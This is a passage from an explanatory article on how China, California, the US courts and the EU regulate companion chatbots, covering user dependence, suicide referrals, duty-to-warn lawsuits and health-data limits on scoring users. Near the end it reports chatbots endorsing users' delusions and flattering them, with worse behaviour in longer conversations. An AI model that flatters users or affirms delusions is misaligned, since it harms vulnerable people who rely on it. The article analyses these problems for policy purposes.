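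Providers must respond to dependence once they have found it, but the rules set no standard for how hard they must look. The December 2025 draft expected providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, according to The Standard's *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human like interaction*, but the final version omits this. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, interpret the final rules in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* as setting a minimum responsibility to identify and respond to risk in specific situations. The rules do not mention delusions or require providers to report users to the police.

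The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals each year, without information that identifies users. The law does not require operators to report individuals to anyone or to detect delusion or dependence.

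The annual figure will be a count of notices, so it will include repeated notices to one person and notices triggered by mistake. An operator with a more sensitive detector will report a higher number even if its users are no worse off. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but not to publish error rates.

Courts are now considering whether American companies must warn the police. The law on stored communications lets a company disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency, as 虎嗅网 explains, but does not set detailed safety standards. In December 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison partly supports each side. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess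 a threat, unlike OpenAI's software, but OpenAI's staff had also reviewed this account and judged it serious enough to ban.

European law mainly limits detection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned the publication of a spouse's name, from which readers could infer sexual orientation. By the same logic, a score for probable psychosis is very likely to be health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. It is less certain that a score for dependence would be. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which most chatbot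 users are not.

A company could ask all its European users for explicit consent to such scoring, but those who agreed would differ from those who refused. For example, users who already suspect the company of spying on them would be among the least likely to agree.

### Watching users or changing the chatbot

People who want companies to intervene more point to what the companies already know. British Columbia argues that a warning to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, and it wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) call for wider detection, arguing that China's rules identify vulnerable people too crudely and should also consider mental state. The argument for intervening is strongest when the danger is severe and explicit and someone can act on the warning, as in the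 Florida case.

The case for intervening is weaker for delusion and dependence. The signs are more ambiguous, precision is poor at low prevalence, and nobody has shown that contacting these users or their families works. Supporters of intervention fairly point out that relatives often notice the problem before the user does, so waiting for users to ask for help will miss many of them.

Opponents of surveillance object to the search itself as well as to its mistakes. A company that looks for dependence has to keep and interpret months of intimate conversation, and the resulting profile could be useful to an advertiser, a court or a buyer of the company. Differential privacy can't remove this risk, because it protects only published results. Li and colleagues accept some monitoring but want companies to collect little, ask for consent, delete data early and avoid building comprehensive psychological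 profiles. They also want companies to have stronger evidence of likely harm before using more restrictive measures, and to consider what people who benefit from the service could lose.

A third approach is to change the chatbot for everyone, so that no one has to decide who is ill. The decision rule still applies, with p equal to the prevalence, because acting on everybody is like using a classifier that flags every user. If one user in 1,000 is affected, a universal change is worthwhile when its benefit to that user is more than 999 times its harm to each of the others. That harm can be close to zero, and the change may even help them. The bookkeeper's colleagues lose nothing useful when a chatbot stops endorsing delusions, and less flattery would probably improve their work.

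Other universal changes do have drawbacks. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that this applies even to information available elsewhere online, so historians and journalists also get less detail. The same announcement included measures that depend on detection, such as more cautious answers after warning signs in recent chats.

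Li and colleagues warn against making a chatbot confrontational whenever a conversation becomes repetitive, because research on social media suggests that exposure to opposing views doesn't always help. They prefer responses that fit the problem. If a chatbot keeps confirming one interpretation of a quarrel, it could say what it doesn't know and invite other explanations. If it keeps relying on a mistaken assumption about the user, it could ask the user to correct that assumption.

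The large differences between models in *DelusionEval* suggest that developers can greatly reduce models' endorsement of delusions without identifying individual users. But even GPT-5.4 behaved worse in longer conversations, so a company that relied only on a better model would give its heaviest users the weakest protection.
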